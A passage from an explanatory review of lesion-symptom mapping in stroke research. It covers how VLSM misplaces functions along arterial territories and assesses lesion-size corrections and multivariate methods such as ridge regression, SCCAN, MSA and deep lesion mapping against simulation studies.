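When Moore and colleagues left out voxels damaged in fewer than 10% of patients, as many clinical studies do, only 22% of the significant results touched the target, compared with 99.8% when the analysis included every voxel damaged in at least one patient. Neither excuse applies to this drop, which probably happened because the rule often excludes the target itself. VLSM can't find a target that isn't in the analysis, but it can still find irrelevant tissue that strokes tend to damage at the same time.

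In the 2026 simulations, larger samples produced significant voxels that covered more of the target, but a larger share of them were outside it. This fits the argument that extra patients make a biased result more significant without making it less biased. However, Moore and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which the displacement shrank as the sample grew. These findings are compatible if part of the error in a small study is due to chance, because more patients would reduce that part but not the part due to the arteries.

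The maps agreed best with the target in the pons, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, where strokes often leave small lesions of similar shape. Mah and colleagues had proposed mapping with small lesions that do not overlap, since these involve little collateral damage. They doubted this would work in general, because such lesions are uncommon and occur mainly in certain places.

### Objections to the simulations

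Mah and colleagues conclude that the error they measured with simulated deficits is a minimum. They argue that real deficits would add to the error from the lesions, because real test scores are noisy and real functions depend on the brain in more complicated ways.

That claim is slightly too strong. Location errors have directions, so two can partly cancel out. Noise also weakens the association between damage and deficit, which shrinks the significant cluster and could bring its centre closer to the true location. Their own more realistic simulations were not clearly worse than the simplest ones. The mean error was 15.9 mm for Brodmann areas and 15.7 mm for single voxels, and it was lower than both when averaged over the different damage thresholds. Still, the earlier simulation that Moore and colleagues cite found that adding noise to the invented scores reduced accuracy. The published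 distances are best taken as a rough estimate of the error in real studies, and there is no strong reason to think they exaggerate it.

The invented deficits were also all-or-nothing, while many real studies use graded scores. Nachev argues that finer scores can't do much about a problem that comes from correlations among the lesions. The 2026 results mostly support him. The average Dice coefficient was 0.055 for graded scores and 0.028 for yes-or-no scores. The share of significant voxels outside the target was 95.8% for graded scores and 98.2% for yes-or-no scores. This small advantage may come partly from corrections for lesion size, which Moore and colleagues could apply only to the graded scores.

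Using the centre of mass is a more serious concern, because it accounts for the entire error in the single-voxel simulations. In response, Mah and colleagues cite a displacement of 15.2 mm for the peak in the Brodmann-area simulations. But they measured that distance from the centre of the true area, so a peak inside the area but near its edge would count as displaced, perhaps by a centimetre or more in a large area. We therefore can't tell from this figure how often the peak was in the wrong area, which a researcher who reports peaks would want to know. Inoue and colleagues did count wrong regions to get their figure of 87%, but they used centres of mass, not peaks.

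Flipping all the lesions into one hemisphere is a smaller concern. Mah and colleagues note that nobody has reported consistent differences between the arteries of the two hemispheres. If there were any, combining the two sides would make the lesions more varied and reduce the bias. Zhao and colleagues didn't need to flip any lesions because their patients had damage only on the left, and the single-voxel error was almost the same, at 16.3 mm.

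The remaining dispute is about which functions the problem affects. In *The next step in modern brain lesion analysis*, a commentary on the study by Mah and colleagues, Karnath and Smith (2014) praise VLSM as a great advance because it rules out regions that are merely vulnerable to stroke. They consider it weak for functions that depend on a network of regions. In what they call the "partial injury problem", two patients may have the same symptom from damage to different parts of the network, and each then counts as evidence against the part the other lost. As a remedy, they point to a study of spatial neglect in 140 patients with acute right-hemisphere damage that based its predictions on the pattern of damage across several regions.

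Nachev replied that anyone who draws anatomical conclusions from strokes needs multivariate analysis, not only people who study networks, because VLSM also misplaces functions that depend on one location. The simulations support him on that last point. Inoue and colleagues found an average error of 2 cm with a single critical region. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* found that univariate methods implicated several irrelevant Brodmann areas even when only one area caused the deficit. However, that study used the same 581 lesions, and Nachev was one of its authors.

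Karnath and Smith are right that VLSM does not implicate a region just because strokes often damage it, but it does wrongly implicate a region that strokes often damage along with the critical tissue. They are also right about partial injury, but the problem doesn't require a network. Lesions that damage different parts of a single Brodmann area produce the same conflicting evidence.

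## Does correcting for lesion size repair the map?

One objection to the simulations that put the error at about 16 mm is that they did not correct for lesion size (the total volume of damaged tissue), as many clinical studies do. A large lesion is more likely than a small one to include any given location, including the tissue a function depends on. Patients with damage at a location irrelevant to the function therefore tend to have larger lesions, which makes them more likely to have the deficit.

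This would happen even if the arteries imposed no pattern on the damage. Suppose 100 patients have small lesions, each with a 10% chance of damaging any given location, and 100 have large lesions, each with a 50% chance. Within each group, damage at one location is unrelated to damage at another. The deficit depends only on location k, and location j is irrelevant:

| Lesions | Patients with damage at j | Of these, with deficit | Patients with j intact | Of these, with deficit |
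|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Large | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| All | 60 | 26 (43%) | 140 | 34 (24%) |

Among patients with lesions of the same size, damage at j does not change the risk of the deficit. But when VLSM pools patients with lesions of different sizes, damage at j appears to raise that risk by 19 percentage points.

### Two ways to correct for size

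The older correction uses regression. The analyst adds lesion size to the model at each voxel:

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_v d_{iv} + \gamma s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *yᵢ* is patient *i*'s deficit score, *dᵢᵥ* is 1 if voxel *v* is damaged and 0 if not, *sᵢ* is the size of the lesion, and εᵢ is the error term. If the score changes linearly with lesion size, β*ᵥ* is the expected difference in score between patients with and without damage at *v* whose lesions are the same size. In the example it is zero at j, as it should be.

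Some analysts instead remove the effect of size from the scores first and then map what is left. This sounds equivalent, but it credits size with everything that size and damage at *v* predict in common. In a linear analysis the estimate shrinks from β*ᵥ* to

$$\beta_v\,(1-\rho_v^2)$$

where ρ*ᵥ* is the correlation between damage at *v* and lesion size. A location with a correlation of 0.3 keeps 91% of its effect, while one with a correlation of 0.7 keeps 51%. The loss is greatest at the locations that large lesions usually hit.

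DeMarco and Turkeltaub (2018), in *A multivariate lesion symptom mapping toolbox and examination of lesion‐volume biases*, introduced software that can also regress lesion size out of each voxel in the lesion maps. According to *Are visual working memory and episodic memory distinct processes?*, they found that removing size from both the scores and the maps corrected the bias most effectively without being too strict. The algebra of linear regression suggests why, since removing size from both recovers β*ᵥ* in full, just as including size in the model would. Their software uses support vector regression, a multivariate method, so the algebra is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

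The other common correction, direct total lesion volume control (dTLVC), leaves the scores alone and rescales the lesion masks. If patient *i* has *Vᵢ* damaged voxels, each of them changes from 1 to

$$x_{iv} = \frac{d_{iv}}{\sqrt{V_i}}$$

and intact voxels stay at 0. Every damaged voxel in a lesion of 100 voxels gets the value 0.1, and every one in a lesion of 10,000 voxels gets 0.01. The squared values in each mask then add up to 1, which is why the method is also described as scaling to unit norm. It gives small lesions more weight, which is sensible because a deficit after a small lesion leaves fewer places where the critical tissue could be.

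But dTLVC doesn't compare patients whose lesions are the same size, since an intact voxel has the value 0 whether the patient's lesion is tiny or huge. If the large lesions in the example have five times the volume of the small ones, dTLVC reduces the correlation between damage at j and the deficit from 0.19 to 0.10. A regression that includes lesion size reduces it to zero.

### Simulations with and without a correction

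Sperber and Karnath (2017), in *Impact of correction factors in human brain lesion‐behavior inference*, argued that the two 2014 simulation studies had not properly used the corrections that real studies apply. They tested a regression for lesion size and a minimum-overlap rule that drops voxels damaged in fewer than 5% of patients. They reported an improvement, with a mean error of 11.5 mm.

Reducing the error from 16 mm to 11.5 mm would remove more than a quarter of it. Xu and colleagues reply that an 11.5 mm error is still large enough to place a function in the wrong lobe, and that Sperber and Karnath obtained this figure under idealised conditions, in which each deficit depended on a single area. They also dispute how the corrections reduced the error.

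They argue that the 5% rule, which excludes voxels damaged in fewer than 5% of patients, reduces the average error by discarding difficult locations. Dropping voxels far from the main arteries improves the average but assumes that researchers may ignore an area because of its blood supply. The rule is also hard to defend as a guard against small samples, because the number of patients it requires per voxel grows with the size of the study. In a study of 10,000 patients, it would discard a voxel damaged in 499 of them.

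The 2026 simulations by Moore and colleagues support this criticism. A 10% rule made significant results far less likely to touch the target, and even a fixed minimum of more than 10 patients lowered the share that touched it to 66.7%. Moore and colleagues call this surprising given Sperber and Karnath's result, and suggest that their many deep targets, where the displacement is weaker, may have hidden a benefit in the cortex. Both results could also be right, because a rule can reduce the average displacement while excluding some targets altogether.

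Inoue and colleagues had already found that adding lesion size as a covariate did not reduce their error, and Xu and colleagues think it would usually increase the error. Xu and colleagues also object that Sperber and Karnath used linear regression, which is unsuitable for yes-or-no deficits. That can't fully explain the improvement from correcting for lesion size, because *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* used logistic regression for its yes-or-no scores and still found that the correction raised accuracy to 71%.

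Moore and colleagues compared both corrections with no correction on a much larger scale. Their averages for univariate analyses were:

| Size correction | Analyses with a significant result | Significant results that touched the target | Dice coefficient | Significant voxels outside the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 68.0% | 0.042 | 96.8% |
| Regression | 68.0% | 70.8% | 0.055 | 95.9% |
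| dTLVC | 57.5% | 81.2% | 0.071 | 94.4% |

They recommend dTLVC, which did best on every measure of accuracy. They suggest that regression removes some of the real effect along with the effect of lesion size. Regression's advantage over no correction may be smaller than it looks, because only the uncorrected average includes the less accurate analyses of yes-or-no scores.

dTLVC also produced fewer significant results, and the accuracy figures count only those. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all analyses that produced a map touching the target: 47.7% with no correction, 48.2% with regression and 46.7% with dTLVC. So dTLVC found the target about as often as no correction did. What it mainly did was prevent some of the maps that missed it. That is useful to a researcher deciding whether to believe a significant result, but it doesn't help one who is trying to find a region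 that other analyses miss.

Even with the best combination of settings (dTLVC, a permutation threshold and no minimum overlap), an average of 84.0% of the significant voxels fell outside the target.

### Why one number cannot describe the damage

The limited improvement makes sense because lesion size measures how much tissue a stroke destroyed, not which tissue. The earlier example of 100 patients, where the map peaked at the irrelevant location b, did not depend on lesion size. If all 100 lesions were equally large, neither correction would change the correlations, and the map would still peak at b.

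Xu and colleagues argue that no single variable can undo an error produced by many variables acting together. They reanalysed the 581 stroke lesions from the 2014 study to estimate how strongly lesion size was related to the chance of damage at each voxel. The relation varied enormously across the brain, in a pattern unlike that of the displacement errors. Correcting for size would therefore penalise tissue that mostly large lesions reach, such as the outer cortex and the borders between arterial territories, and favour tissue elsewhere. Because size is a rough indicator of collateral damage, they accept that the correction might reduce the error at some voxels, but they expect it mostly to replace one distortion with another.

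### Is size a cause of the deficit or a sign of what was hit?

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its place in the chain of causes. In the first example, lesion size was a confounder. It made damage at both j and k more likely, so damage at j was associated with the deficit without causing it. Adjusting for size removed that association.

Lesion size can also be a consequence of which regions the stroke destroyed. Suppose a function depends on a region c at the outer edge of an artery's territory, and only large strokes reach it. Of 100 patients, 60 have small lesions that miss c, and none has the deficit. The other 40 have large lesions. The 36 whose lesions include c have the deficit, and the other 4 do not. Size predicts the deficit very well, but only because it correlates with damage to c.

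Without a correction, the estimated effect of damage at c is 1, the true value. If the analyst removes size from the scores, the estimate falls to 0.16. Adding size to the model instead keeps the estimate at 1, but the comparison then depends on the 4 large lesions that missed c. Real scores are noisy, and at the same noise level the analyst would need more than six times as many patients to match the precision of the uncorrected estimate. If all 40 large lesions had reached c, the data could not separate the effect of c from that of size.

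dTLVC does less harm here. If the large lesions are all the same size, it rescales every damaged value at c by the same amount and the correlation stays at 1. The same mildness explains why it removed only half of the false correlation at j.

Correcting for lesion size can also hide the effects of damage when a function depends on a lot of tissue. If every damaged voxel adds the same small amount to a deficit, the deficit score is proportional to lesion size. Once size is in the model, it explains the score completely, and the corrected map is blank even though every voxel has an effect. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression*, following DeMarco and Turkeltaub, explains that the correction changes the question from whether damage in an area is associated with a deficit to whether the deficit is more strongly related to damage there than to damage elsewhere.

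The choice of correction can greatly change the results for real language scores. *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size to predictions* used VLSM in people with aphasia after a stroke, controlling for lesion size at each voxel. It identified regions for overall aphasia severity, picture naming and semantic deficits, but damage to those regions was no more closely related to the scores than total lesion size was. Removing size from the scores instead eliminated the effects for severity and naming, and large parts of the effects for speech production and speech recognition.

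The regions for severity and naming may have been false associations due to large lesions, or the stricter correction may have erased real effects. Overall severity combines several abilities, so it plausibly depends on much of the left hemisphere. The correction should therefore remove most of its map even if every region on it was correct. The effects for speech production and recognition are better evidence that location matters, because they remained after a correction that tends to remove too much.

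In *The strange role of brain lesion size in cognitive neuropsychology*, Sperber concludes that there can be no generally valid account of how lesion size, location and deficits cause one another. He rejects using size as a routine covariate and writes that correcting for it has "only situational benefits". This is more cautious than the position he took with Karnath in 2017, but the two are compatible, because a correction can reduce the average error across many simulated functions and still be wrong for a particular real function.

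### When a correction is justified

Correcting for lesion size is well justified when there is independent reason to think that a function depends on a small part of the brain, and when the sample includes lesions of similar size that hit the suspected region and lesions that spare it. Researchers can check the second condition before they look at any scores by calculating the correlation between lesion size and damage at each voxel. Where this correlation is close to 1, a negative result after correction is very weak evidence that the function doesn't depend on that voxel.

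The case for correcting for lesion size is weak when the deficit is a broad severity score, or when only large strokes reach the region. A correlation between lesion size and the deficit isn't enough to decide whether to correct, because it appears in all the situations above. Moore and colleagues, citing DeMarco and Turkeltaub, advise researchers to choose the method that suits their question. False associations are less of a problem in a study meant to find every region that might be involved than in one that claims a particular region is necessary.

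Researchers who don't know which situation they are in can publish the maps with and without the correction. *The cognitive and neural underpinnings of discourse coherence in post-stroke aphasia* presents both because of the argument that the correction penalises some regions and favours others. The role of a region that disappears after correction then remains an open question. Moore and colleagues go further and say that a region which survives both a liberal and a strict analysis can be confidently interpreted as causal. That is too strong if both analyses test one voxel at a time, because if all the lesions in a sample were the same size, location b would survive any correction for size. To reject b, an analysis has to account for where else each patient has damage.

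## Do methods that analyse all regions together find the true place?

In the example of 100 patients, VLSM put the peak at b, the irrelevant location, because it tested b without taking account of damage to the critical area. A multiple regression fits all four locations at once:

$$y_i = \alpha + w_1 a_{1i} + w_2 a_{2i} + w_3 a_{3i} + w_b b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if patient *i* has the deficit, and each location variable is 1 if that location is damaged. Each weight *w* is the change in the deficit associated with damage at one location when the other three stay the same. The best fit gives a1, a2 and a3 weights of 1 and b a weight of 0, and it correctly predicts whether each patient has the deficit.

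The weight of b now comes from comparing the 10 patients who lost only b with the 30 who lost none of the four. Neither group has the deficit, so the weight is zero. VLSM compared all 70 patients who lost b with the other 30. The regression avoids the error but relies on fewer patients, and with noisy scores its estimate for b would be about 1.7 times as uncertain. If one of the 10 patients had the deficit for some other reason, the weight of b would rise to 0.1 and the other three weights would each fall to 0.9.

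The regression also assumes that the effects add up. Nobody in the example lost part of the critical area, A, and kept b, so the data fit equally well with a rule that a deficit requires damage to both b and some part of A. Only patients who lost a1, a2 or a3 but kept b could rule this out.

### More voxels than patients

A real scan has far more voxels than a study has patients. Ivanova, Herron and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical comparison of univariate versus multivariate methods*, put the typical ratio at one patient to 100 or 1,000 voxels. With more weights than patients, endless different sets of weights can fit the scores perfectly. Multivariate methods therefore add a penalty on large weights, which makes the problem solvable but can bring back the error. Ridge regression, a common version, chooses the weights that minimise

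$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

where *ŷᵢ* is the predicted score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the 100 patients, the weights are:

| Penalty λ | Weight of each part of A | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Once λ exceeds 6, the map peaks at b again, even though the analysis includes every location. A single weight on b helps to predict the deficit in 60 patients, while the critical area needs three weights to do the same, so the penalty is smaller when the model uses b. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, has a more drastic effect because it sets many weights to exactly zero. In the example, a lasso penalty between 8 and 36 removes a1, a2 and a3 from the map and keeps only b, and a stronger penalty leaves the map empty.

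Adding patients helps here, although it did not with VLSM. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, a ridge penalty of 10 gives the same weights as a penalty of 1 does with 100, so the peak returns to the critical area. Analysts usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model to some patients and testing its predictions on others. In clean data like these, cross-validation would favour a weak penalty. Noisy scores and small samples favour a stronger one, so the peak is most likely to fall outside the critical area again in a typical clinical study.

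### How four methods make a map

Support vector regression is the method researchers have used most often for multivariate lesion mapping. In its simplest form it gives each voxel a weight, and it chooses the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v w_v^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\ |y_i - \hat{y}_i| - \epsilon)$$

The first term is a ridge penalty. The second adds up the prediction errors, ignoring any smaller than ε. A larger *C* gives the errors more weight relative to the penalty. Lesion studies usually add a radial kernel, which compares whole lesions instead of single voxels and predicts a patient's score from the scores of patients with similar lesions. This allows for effects that do not simply add up, but it leaves no direct weight for each voxel. The software therefore has to reconstruct an approximate map of voxel weights from the fitted model, and Pombo and colleagues note that nobody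 has measured the spatial bias this step introduces. The software then uses permutation to find which weights are larger than expected by chance. Pombo and colleagues warn that the resulting p-value shows how relevant a voxel is within the model, and does not test whether the voxel is associated with the deficit.

Sparse canonical correlation analysis, or SCCAN, looks for a set of voxel weights such that each patient's weighted total of damage correlates as closely as possible with the score:

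$$\max_w\ \text{corr}(Xw,\ y)$$

The matrix *X* has one row per patient and one column per voxel. A limit on the voxels' weights forces many of the weights to zero. The voxels with nonzero weights form the map, and none of them has to pass its own significance test. To set the limit, the analyst tries a range of values, fits the model to 90% of the patients each time, and keeps the value whose model best predicts the scores of the other 10%.

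Multi-perturbation Shapley value Analysis (MSA) scores regions by a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* applied it in the following steps:

1. Record how much of each brain region every patient has lost, either as a percentage or as a yes-or-no value.
2. Train a program to predict performance from the pattern of damage. With 41 regions there are about 2.2 trillion possible yes-or-no patterns, so the program has to supply the performance for nearly all of them.
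3. Start with every region damaged, restore the regions one at a time in some order, and note how much the predicted performance rises at each step.
4. Repeat this for many orders and average the rises for each region.

In symbols, the score of region *k* among *N* regions is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_R \left[ v(S_k^R \cup \{k\}) - v(S_k^R) \right]$$

where *R* runs over all orders, *S* is the set of regions already restored when *k*'s turn comes, and *v* is performance with only that set intact. Suppose the true rule for the 100 patients is that performance is normal when all of A is intact. Restoring b never changes anything, so b scores 0. Performance recovers when the last of a1, a2 and a3 comes back, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3.

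That result uses the true rule, but MSA has to learn the rule from patients. In most of its simulations the study used a regression tree for this, a program that repeatedly splits patients into groups, each time choosing the split that best separates their scores. For the 100 patients, the first split is on whether b is damaged. Everyone whose b is intact is well, so the tree predicts normal performance whenever b is intact, whatever the damage to A. It then splits the other 70 patients by damage to a1, a2 and a3. Its predictions are right for all 100 patients, but the scores MSA computes from them are 0.75 for b and 0.08 for each part of A.

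The tree has learned the other rule that fits the data, in which a deficit requires damage to b as well. Pombo and colleagues point out that a model can predict a deficit perfectly without identifying any of the critical areas. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a lesion map is right.

Their own method, deep lesion mapping, trains a neural network on lesions and deficits together. One part of the network compresses each patient's lesion and deficit into a short list of numbers, *z*. A second part tries to redraw the lesion from *z*. A third part draws a map *m* of the tissue on which the function is supposed to depend, called the substrate, and the network predicts the deficit from the overlap between this map and the lesion:

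$$P(\text{deficit}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_v x_v\, m_v(z)\Big)$$

Here *xᵥ* is 1 if voxel *v* is damaged, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y \mid x, z) + \log P(x \mid z)\right] - D_{KL}$$

The first term is higher when the network predicts the deficits well, and the second is higher when it redraws the lesions well. The last term penalises lists of numbers that are far from a standard normal distribution, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual patients. After training, the analyst averages many maps drawn by the network and chooses a cut-off that predicts the deficits of patients set aside for this purpose.

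The second term is the main innovation. To redraw the lesions, this network has to learn which voxels strokes tend to damage together, which support vector regression and SCCAN do not explicitly model.

### Tests that favour multivariate methods

The 2014 study by Mah and colleagues was early evidence that joint analysis could work on real strokes. When the invented deficit followed damage to BA 39 or BA 44, a classifier that used all the damage together recovered the two areas with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect for both. Ivanova and colleagues object that the study did not specify its statistical threshold or measure how far the classifier's result was displaced, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

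Pustina and colleagues, who introduced SCCAN to lesion mapping in 2018, also reported that it was more accurate than VLSM. Ivanova and colleagues argue that SCCAN's consistent advantage depended on using the lenient false discovery rate correction for VLSM. With a stricter correction, VLSM came close to SCCAN on several measures. SCCAN was better when a deficit depended on the average damage to three regions, but had no significant advantage for the other two- and three-region networks in the study. SCCAN's overlap with the true region was modest, with Dice coefficients mostly below 0.5 and often below 0.2.

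Pombo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 5,500 scans from 4,788 stroke patients. They invented functions that depended on 16 patterns of brain tissue derived from published functional imaging. In the main test, a patient counted as having the deficit if the lesion destroyed more than 1% of the pattern. With 5,000 scans, deep lesion mapping reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.715, compared with 0.578 for support vector regression.

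They also changed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. A version that learned to predict deficits but not to redraw lesions scored 0.628. A standard image-processing network of similar size, trained directly to find the map that best predicted the deficits, scored only 0.475, worse than support vector regression. A more flexible model is therefore not necessarily better, and learning the pattern of the lesions seems to help.

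They then repeated the single-voxel test that had produced the 15.7 mm error in 2014:

| Method | Mean displacement |
|---|---|
| VLSM | 8.5 mm |
| Support vector regression | 5.5 mm |
| SCCAN | 4.5 mm |
| Deep lesion mapping | 2.0 mm |

These distances cannot be compared with the earlier one, because Pombo and colleagues measured errors within flat slices of the brain and so missed any shift out of the slice. The ranking is more informative, because all three multivariate methods came closer to the true place than VLSM, though none had an error of zero.

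Two features of the study probably favour deep lesion mapping. First, the simulations produced each deficit from the overlap between a lesion and a map, which is the same rule the network uses to predict deficits. A harder test would use a different rule, such as a deficit that requires damage to two particular regions at once. Second, the sample was large. With 5,000 scans, the network reconstructed unfamiliar lesions with a Dice coefficient of 0.713, but with 200 the coefficient was only 0.302. Deep lesion mapping still did better than the other methods in small samples, but this advantage can't have come from the network learning the shapes of strokes well.

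Performance also fell when patients differed in how their brains were organised. In one simulation, half the deficits depended on one pattern of tissue and half on another. VLSM and SCCAN tended to highlight a place midway between the two, which was wrong for every patient. Deep lesion mapping did best, but even with 5,000 scans it missed much of the critical tissue.

### The perfect scores in 581 strokes

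*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* reported the strongest result for any multivariate method. The study divided the 581 lesions from 2014 into 41 Brodmann areas and simulated deficits that depended on one or two of those areas. It compared MSA with VLSM applied to whole areas instead of voxels. Accuracy is the share of the 41 areas that a method correctly classified as involved or not involved. Misplaced contribution is the share of the total score that a method gave to irrelevant areas.

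| Invented deficit | Accuracy, VLSM | Accuracy, MSA | Misplaced, VLSM | Misplaced, MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, yes or no | 48% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| One area, graded | 46% | 95% | 87% | 7% |
| Two areas, yes or no, damage to either is enough | 35% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Two areas, yes or no, both must be damaged | 47% | 93% | 86% | 12% |
| Two areas, graded by their average damage | 33% | 64% | 87% | 19% |
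| BA 39 and BA 44, graded by their average damage | 29% | 33% | 89% | 20% |

Correcting for lesion size raised VLSM's accuracy to 71% in the first row and cut the misplaced share of its contribution to 26%. For graded deficits, the correction raised accuracy to 62% but left 83% of the contribution misplaced.

The perfect score in the first row follows almost automatically from the design. The study counted an area as damaged if the patient had lost more than a certain amount of it, and used this yes-or-no value for the true area to decide who had the deficit. It then gave MSA the same yes-or-no values for all 41 areas, so one column of the input matched the deficit exactly. A regression tree can predict the deficit with a single split on that column, and splitting on other areas would add nothing, so MSA gives all the credit to the right area.

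VLSM had the same column, and the association there was also perfect. VLSM scored lower because the test counted every other significant area as a mistake. As with single voxels in 2014, the strongest association would have been in the right place every time, except when there were ties. The first row does show that VLSM produces many false associations in these patients. But it is poor evidence that MSA can find an unknown function, because the boundaries of a real function need not match any area in the atlas, and nobody knows how much damage is enough to cause a deficit.

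The last row is closer to a real problem, although the functions still follow the borders of the atlas. MSA correctly classified only a third of the areas, hardly more than VLSM. The two measures seem to conflict because accuracy counts any positive score for an irrelevant area as a mistake. MSA assigned positive scores to about 27 of the 39 irrelevant areas, but these shared only 20% of the total, or less than 1% each, while the two true areas received the other 80%. A researcher would therefore have a good chance of finding BA 39 and BA 44 by looking at the largest scores, but would name most of the brain by listing every area with a positive score.

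Both measures are hard to interpret. When one area out of 41 is critical, a method that named no areas would be 98% accurate, so MSA's 95% accuracy for graded deficits is meaningful only because MSA also found the critical area. The misplaced contribution is a fairer measure of MSA than of VLSM. MSA's Shapley values divide the whole brain's performance among areas, so the share assigned to the wrong areas is meaningful. VLSM's test statistics measure the strength of evidence for an association, and there is no reason to treat their sum as a quantity to divide among areas.

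The study also trained MSA in two or three ways for each simulation and kept the results with the highest accuracy. If accuracy means the same there as elsewhere in the study, this choice required knowing the true areas, which researchers do not know when they study real patients.

Noise weakened MSA when a deficit required damage to both of two areas. MSA's misplaced contribution was 12% without noise, 23% when the researchers randomised the deficit in 10% of cases, and 53% when they randomised it in half. VLSM's misplaced contribution stayed at 86% throughout. MSA's accuracy rose from 93% to 97% over the same range, but these figures are not comparable because the researchers ignored contributions below 0.001 only in the noisy simulations.

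The study tested a second multivariate method, which removes one area at a time from the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. It also scored perfectly for the simplest deficits. In the two-area case with 10% noise, however, it was 100% accurate but misplaced 95% of the contribution, and those two figures are hard to reconcile. The method is weak when strokes damage areas together. If a neighbour carries nearly the same information as the critical area, removing the critical area barely affects the predictions, so that area looks unimportant.

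### Tests that find no clear winner

Ivanova and colleagues compared five versions of VLSM with eight multivariate methods, using lesions from 340 people with long-standing left-hemisphere strokes. They thought earlier studies had made VLSM look worse than it was by leaving out standard precautions, so they corrected every method for lesion size and set the thresholds by permutation. In the simulations with a single critical region, the simulated score fell in proportion to how much of that region the lesion had destroyed. They varied the region, the noise and the number of patients, which was mostly between 32 and 128.

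They concluded that neither approach was clearly better overall. A selection of their single-region results shows why:

| Method | Displacement | Dice coefficient | Inside against outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSM, strictest threshold | 6.1 mm | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| VLSM, most lenient threshold | 7.6 mm | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Support vector regression | 6.0 mm | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Singular value decomposition with ridge penalty | 8.0 mm | 0.05 | 0.66 |
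| Partial least squares | 12.9 mm | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Independent component analysis with ridge penalty | 13.1 mm | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The last column compares the map's values inside the true region with those outside it, using zero for any part of the region that the map missed. It is 1 if every value inside is higher than every value outside, and −1 if every value inside is lower.

Support vector regression was the best of the 13 methods by displacement and overlap, just ahead of strict VLSM. By the last measure, it was the second worst, and the most lenient version of VLSM was the best. A strict method marks a small area close to the right place but misses some of the true region, while a lenient method covers the region and gives it high values but also marks a lot of tissue around it. Which method is best depends on whether the researcher is more concerned about missing critical tissue or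 including irrelevant tissue.

The displacements are averages of six different distances, three of which are measured to the nearest point of the true region and not to its centre. They are useful for comparing the methods with one another, but they cannot be compared directly with the much larger 16 mm reported in 2014.

Six of the eight multivariate methods first condensed the lesions into fewer components, each a pattern of damage that recurred across patients, and then related those components to the scores. These six methods had larger displacements than any version of VLSM, probably because the components describe the lesions without regard to the scores. Partial least squares also had larger displacements than any version of VLSM. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found by a method similar to the six, for example, mostly matched arterial territories. A regression that gives weight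 to such a component weights the whole territory, so the method builds in the arterial pattern that multivariate analysis is supposed to remove.

Correcting for lesion size also helped the multivariate methods more than VLSM. In a separate test with smaller regions and the noisiest scores, it reduced displacement by 3 to 8 mm for the multivariate methods and by 2 to 3 mm for VLSM. This conflicts with the claim in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* that multivariate methods do not require the correction. That study's tests of MSA were too easy to support the claim, because most of the simulations had no noise and all used the true borders of the critical areas.

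Ivanova and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation by Sperber, Wiesen and Karnath in which support vector regression also displaced functions along the blood vessels, even after a correction for lesion size, and had a larger error than VLSM. Sperber and colleagues tested single voxels in one horizontal slice of the brain, so the result may not hold everywhere. But it does show that including all the voxels in one model is not enough to remove the error.

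Studies of real deficits have not settled the question. Ivanova and colleagues cite a study of people who could no longer mime tool use, in which a multivariate method found a network of regions and VLSM did not. They also cite several studies in which VLSM did find separate regions of a network. Nobody knows the true network in any of these cases, so the method that reports more regions may be more sensitive or may just make more mistakes.

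### Why the tests disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Ivanova and colleagues did not test SCCAN, MSA or deep lesion mapping, so their poor results for methods that condense the lesions first are not evidence against those three. The one method that both they and Pombo and colleagues tested, support vector regression, did at least as well as VLSM on displacement and overlap in both studies.

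The simulations also differed in how closely they matched the assumptions of the favoured method. MSA did best when its inputs included the exact variable that caused the deficit. Deep lesion mapping did best when deficits depended on overlap with a map. These simulations fairly test whether a method works when its assumptions are true, but a researcher studying a real deficit doesn't know whether those assumptions are true.

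Who ran the tests may also matter, because people tend to know best how to tune the method they work with. The studies that most favour SCCAN, deep lesion mapping and MSA all had authors who had helped develop those methods. Nina Dronkers, who co-wrote the comparison that found no clear winner, also co-wrote the original VLSM paper. These connections do not make any of the results wrong.

Noise probably accounts for much of the rest. In the simulations by Pombo and colleagues, support vector regression beat SCCAN on overlap in large, clean samples, but SCCAN generally did better once they had flipped more than 10% of the yes-or-no labels. With moderately noisy graded scores, support vector regression produced false voxels further from the true tissue than VLSM did. Of the three older methods, noise seemed to affect VLSM least. Pombo and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity, which gives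 it little freedom to fit the noise but also prevents it from correcting for the pattern of the lesions.

Small samples also put multivariate methods at a disadvantage. Ivanova and colleagues found that up to a sample of about 80, these methods needed 10 to 20 more patients than VLSM to detect anything as often. Sample size might affect where the peak falls too, because the ridge example suggests that a penalty of a given strength distorts the weights more when there are fewer patients. This could help to explain why support vector regression was better than VLSM in the single-voxel test with 5,500 scans but worse in the 2019 simulation. The choice of settings may also have contributed, since Pombo and colleagues tuned them for each simulation, while Ivanova and colleagues used fixed values that had worked well in earlier studies.

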